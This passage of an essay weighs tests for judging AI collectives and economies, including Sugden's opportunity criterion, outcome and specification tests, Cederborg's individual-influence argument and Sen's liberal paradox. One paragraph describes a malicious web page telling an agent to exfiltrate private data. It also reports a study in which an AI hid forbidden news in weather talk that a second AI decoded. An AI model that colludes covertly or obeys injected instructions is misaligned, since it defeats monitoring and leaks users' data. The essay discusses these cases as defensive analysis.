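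The economist Robert Sugden reached a similar test by starting from a different problem. Economists usually justify markets by saying that markets satisfy people's preferences, but experiments suggest that many people have no coherent preferences to satisfy. *The Opportunity Criterion* (Sugden 2004) proposed judging an economy by people's opportunities instead. Sugden later wrote in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that each person should be able to satisfy whatever preferences they want to act on when they face a choice. He compares the consumer to a sovereign, who gives orders rather than submitting preferences for an observer to weigh.

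In Sugden's 2004 model, rational dealers compete to trade with irrational consumers, and the resulting economy meets his criterion. Competition would help even the ticket buyer with cyclic preferences, because a dealer who charged three cents for a round trip would lose business to one who charged two. The market for peppers and mushrooms also passes the exchange test, although it has no utility function.

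Christian Schubert, a critic of Sugden, pointed out that people sometimes want to restrict their own future choices, as a smoker who hopes to quit might. Competitive markets serve such people badly, since they supply ways to escape a restriction as readily as they supply the restriction. Sugden accepts that his criterion may need amending for these cases but thinks they are exceptional. He also doubts Schubert's evidence that too much choice overwhelms people. In a well-known experiment, shoppers who could sample 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers who could sample six, but later research did not replicate the result. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on self-determination theory, considers Sugden's criterion a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough.

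A more serious problem for judging an AI economy is that the test leaves out anyone who isn't party to a deal. The farmer lost the field to the data centre through a voluntary lease, and the families who needed the food weren't party to it. Sugden's slogan is that the market gives people what they want and are "willing to pay for", which leaves out people who can't pay. The Foresight chapter likewise refers to civilization's benefits to "its engaged entities". One reader compared people among superintelligent AIs to orangutans, which have gained nothing from humans' voluntary dealings with each other.

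The Foresight Institute answers that the framework needs checks and balances as well as trade. To prevent tyranny, the framers of the US Constitution set institutions against one another and gave each official as little power as the job required, accepting a slower government in return. If every AI is a small player among many, each has an interest in keeping the rules that let it use the others' work. This could restrain a strong AI that wanted to rob a weak one. But it wouldn't stop the power station's owners from agreeing to burn the dirtier fuel, since that breaks no rule. The neighbours could stop them if they had a legal right to clean air, because the owners would then have to buy their consent. Somebody has to decide who gets such rights before trading starts, though, and the exchange test provides no basis for that decision.

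### Outcomes for people

We could instead judge a process by what it does to people, regardless of who runs it or what they want. Yudkowsky's original definition of Friendly AI was close to this, since it described outward behaviour. Critch's production web also suggests such a test, because the harm is the same whichever companies take part.

The outcomes test works well for the five polluting countries. All five end up worse off than if none had polluted, and we can see that this is a failure without working out whether the countries together form an agent. The production web is a harder case because it would pass the test for years and fail only when nobody could shut it down.

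Großmann compares judging an AI by its results to reasoning from hindsight. In negligence cases, courts ask what a person could have known at the time, and a bad result isn't enough to prove fault. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People would probably have welcomed the invention, but if transformers later caused severe harm, it would fail the outcomes test. The test doesn't specify how many years to wait before deciding.

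Judging an inventor by hindsight is unfair, but that matters less when deciding whether to let a process continue. People can close a road after a series of accidents without blaming its designer. They still need to agree on what counts as a bad outcome. Agreement should be easier on the worst outcomes than on the best ones, since almost everyone wants food, water and air. Even so, people would have to write the standard down in advance, because AI may change what they want, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". Otherwise, a population that machines had taught to be content might report that everything was going well.

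The remaining difficulty is timing. People could forecast outcomes instead of waiting for them, but Großmann cites a proof that no general method can decide, for every sufficiently complex system, whether its next action will cause harm. This worst-case result doesn't rule out good forecasts in particular cases. For example, one can predict trouble for a city that is selling its reservoirs. Early warning signs, such as the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, can also help, but they measure how much control people have, which a different test covers.

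### Written specifications and role norms

We usually judge referees by whether they apply the rules, which we can do without knowing their personal goals. The adherence test judges a collective the same way, by whether it follows a written specification or the norms of its role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes the common practice of defining human values as preferences, and proposes aligning AI with norms suited to its social role instead.

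This test produced a clear result for the consultancy of language models, because graders could compare its lending plan with a list of principles before any bank carried it out. The test is much less useful for a whole economy, which has no specification even if every firm in it does.

A specification also covers only what its writers foresaw. Großmann gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. This looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction. The same help could then assist somebody who wanted to build a weapon, and no earlier specification could have named the pathogen. He mentions Gabriel and Keeling's proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, but replies that somebody must then define what makes the process fair.

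One way to deal with surprises is to list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend building AI systems from many agents with deliberately limited abilities. Each agent has a contract that states what information it can receive, which tools it can use and what it must report, and the system keeps records that let people trace a failure to its source. An agent can't take an action that its contract doesn't list, even if nobody foresaw the danger. The coordinating agent needs limits too, or it effectively becomes a single powerful AI. Hyland and colleagues accept that such a system has less general ability for the same computing power, and they don't claim it is always better.

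They warn, for example, against giving one agent access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication at the same time. A malicious web page could instruct such an agent to send the private data away. Suppose a company gives each kind of access to a different agent. No agent can now leak the data alone, but the three can leak it together if they can pass messages. Monitoring the messages may not be enough. The Foresight chapter describes a study in which an AI wasn't allowed to disclose bad news it had about Microsoft, but could discuss the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI understood the hint.

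Hyland and colleagues list collusion among the problems their proposal would have to solve, along with powerful interests capturing the regulators and some groups having too little representation. A permission list therefore makes surprises from single agents less likely, but it is a much weaker guide to what permitted actions will do in combination.

### Influence that people keep

A collective passes the influence test if people can correct it, leave it or block what it does to them. In his January 2025 essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg argues that an AI can't be safe for individuals unless they have some influence of this kind. He considers AIs that take their goals from billions of people at once, and asks what an ordinary person, Steve, should expect from them.

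Suppose the AI chooses whatever would beat every alternative in a majority vote. If 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer, the AI makes that 49% suffer as much as possible. A human majority that barely cared wouldn't risk a civil war over this, but a powerful enough AI removes the risk.

Adding up utilities can be just as bad. One way to put people on a common scale is to rescale each person's utilities to have the same variance across the options. Suppose a fanatic values one of N options at 1 and all the others at 0. The standard deviation of these values is about 1/√N, so rescaling it to 1 makes the favourite worth about √N more than any other option. For somebody who values half of the options at 1 and the rest at 0, the gap after rescaling is only 2. With 10²² options, which is a small number if each option specifies every detail of a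 possible future, the fanatic outweighs about 50 billion such people.

The most recently published version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition has a different flaw. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain on the assumption that if the talks fail, one of them will be chosen at random to decide. Suppose there are 1,000 delegates, and one represents Bill, who wants to inflict a loss of 10,000 on everybody else. If the talks fail, the others each face an expected loss of 10, so each would give up as much as 10 to satisfy him. If he wanted to inflict a loss of 100,000, each would give up as much as 100, so Bill gets more by having crueller wishes. Restricting the delegates to Pareto improvements wouldn't help, because whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, at least one person among billions will be worse off.

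Cederborg thinks these designs all fail because they give Steve almost no say in what the AI wants to happen to him. Constraints would not reliably protect him, since a clever AI can find ways around most of them. Humanity cannot object on his behalf either, because it has no will of its own until somebody picks a rule for settling disagreements, and different rules give it completely different wills.

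He also argues that no AI can both do what a group wants and give each person this kind of influence. In his example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and wants to remain someone who likes it. Everyone else would prefer him to change, the AI can change him without side effects, and nobody cares about autonomy as a principle. If the AI does what the group wants, it will change Dave and so deny him a real say about himself.

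This argument shows that the two aims can conflict, but Cederborg goes further than the example supports when he concludes that any AI that serves a group would be extremely bad for individuals in expectation. If most people wish Steve well, he has some reason to hope that an AI that serves them will too, though Bill's case shows how a bad rule could disappoint him. Cederborg himself describes influence as necessary for basic safety but far from sufficient. When readers objected that developers are more likely to build AIs that follow instructions, he answered that people might later use such an AI to build one that serves a group.

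The influence test works well for the production web, which fails it as soon as the boards give up the meetings at which they could correct their chief executives, long before anyone goes hungry. It works badly for a power station that already burns the dirtier fuel, because if everybody affected had a veto, someone could also block the switch to a cleaner one. Almost everything a large collective does affects somebody, so a veto for everyone affected could stop it from doing anything.

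Cederborg's answer would be to give each person influence only over preferences about that person. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, an earlier post of his, suggests that the AI should count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if he would approve of counting it. This protects Dave without giving him a veto over everything else. But it doesn't protect the power station's neighbours, because the owners' preferences are about fuel, not the neighbours.

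### Sen's liberal paradox

Even if people have influence only over private matters, that influence can conflict with voluntary exchange. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) started from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal because, for instance, it could let other people choose the colour of your walls. Sen found that protecting private choices can also conflict with unanimity.

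His example involves two men, here called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would prefer to make Prude read it.

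If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's own reading is affected. He prefers not to read it, so a liberal society ranks "nobody" above "Prude". If the choice is between Lewd and nobody, Lewd should decide, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so a society that respects unanimity does too. Society therefore prefers nobody to Prude, Prude to Lewd, and Lewd to nobody, a cycle that, according to Econlib, "ties the liberal society in knots".

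Sen proved that no rule can accept every combination of rankings, respect unanimity, let at least two people each decide between some pair of options, and always avoid cycles. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Sen's doesn't need the independence condition. Suppose one person decides between w and x, and another between y and z. The first ranks the four options z, w, x, y and the second ranks them x, y, z, w. Society must put w above x because the first person does, and y above z because the second does. Both put x above y and z above w, so if everyone else does too, unanimity requires society to do the same. Society then prefers w to x, x to y, y to z, and z to w, which is a cycle. If the two pairs have one option in common, the result is a cycle of three, as with the book. If both people decide between the same two options, they contradict each other whenever they disagree.

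If each man decides for himself, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it. Both would rather sign a contract under which Prude reads it and Lewd doesn't, so the exchange test favours the contract. But once Lewd has handed over the book, Prude would prefer to put it down. The influence test allows this, since his reading is his own business. Lewd can foresee this and won't sign unless the contract is binding. A binding contract, though, would let somebody make Prude go on reading after he had asked to stop, which the influence test forbids.

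Sugden's version of the exchange test avoids the conflict. He assigns no value to an opportunity to restrict one's future opportunities, so he doesn't need to make the contract binding. The drawback is that Lewd reads the book, an outcome both men like less than the deal.

Cederborg's rule could also break the cycle. If only Prude's preferences about his own reading count, and he wants to avoid the book, he counts as preferring "Lewd" to "Prude". The unanimity disappears, and Lewd reads the book. But the rule makes an exception for concern about somebody's well-being. If Prude wants to protect Lewd from corruption, and Lewd sincerely thinks the novel would do Prude good, both preferences count again and the cycle returns.

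Other attempts to soften the paradox have had limited success. Some hoped it might disappear if people could understand the same events differently, but Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights and unanimity can still conflict. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, finds a version of the paradox in Philip Pettit's account of freedom, on which people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. This matters for the influence test, which also protects people by limiting what others could do to them.

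### Nine cases compared

The table applies the tests to one harmful result from each kind of collective. "Warns" means the test flags the result, "late" means it does so only when the harm is hard to undo, and "misses" means it does not flag the result at all. "Depends" means the answer depends on what somebody wrote in the specification, and a dash means the test doesn't apply. The influence column uses the broad version of the test, which covers everyone the collective affects.

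| Case | Agreement | Exchange | Outcomes | Adherence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee that adopts the dangerous plan D | — | warns | warns | depends | warns |
| Chemical plant whose engineers vote on each part | — | — | late | misses | warns |
| Ann and Ben's machine, which pollutes a river | warns | misses | warns | depends | warns |
| Market in which people with nothing to sell starve | warns | misses | warns | — | warns |
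| Couple whose weights drift | — | misses | warns | — | misses |
| Power station whose owners agree to burn dirtier fuel | warns | misses | warns | depends | warns |
| Five countries that pollute one another | warns | misses | warns | — | warns |
| Consultancy that writes the lending plan | — | misses | late | warns | depends |
| Production web | — | misses | late | — | warns |
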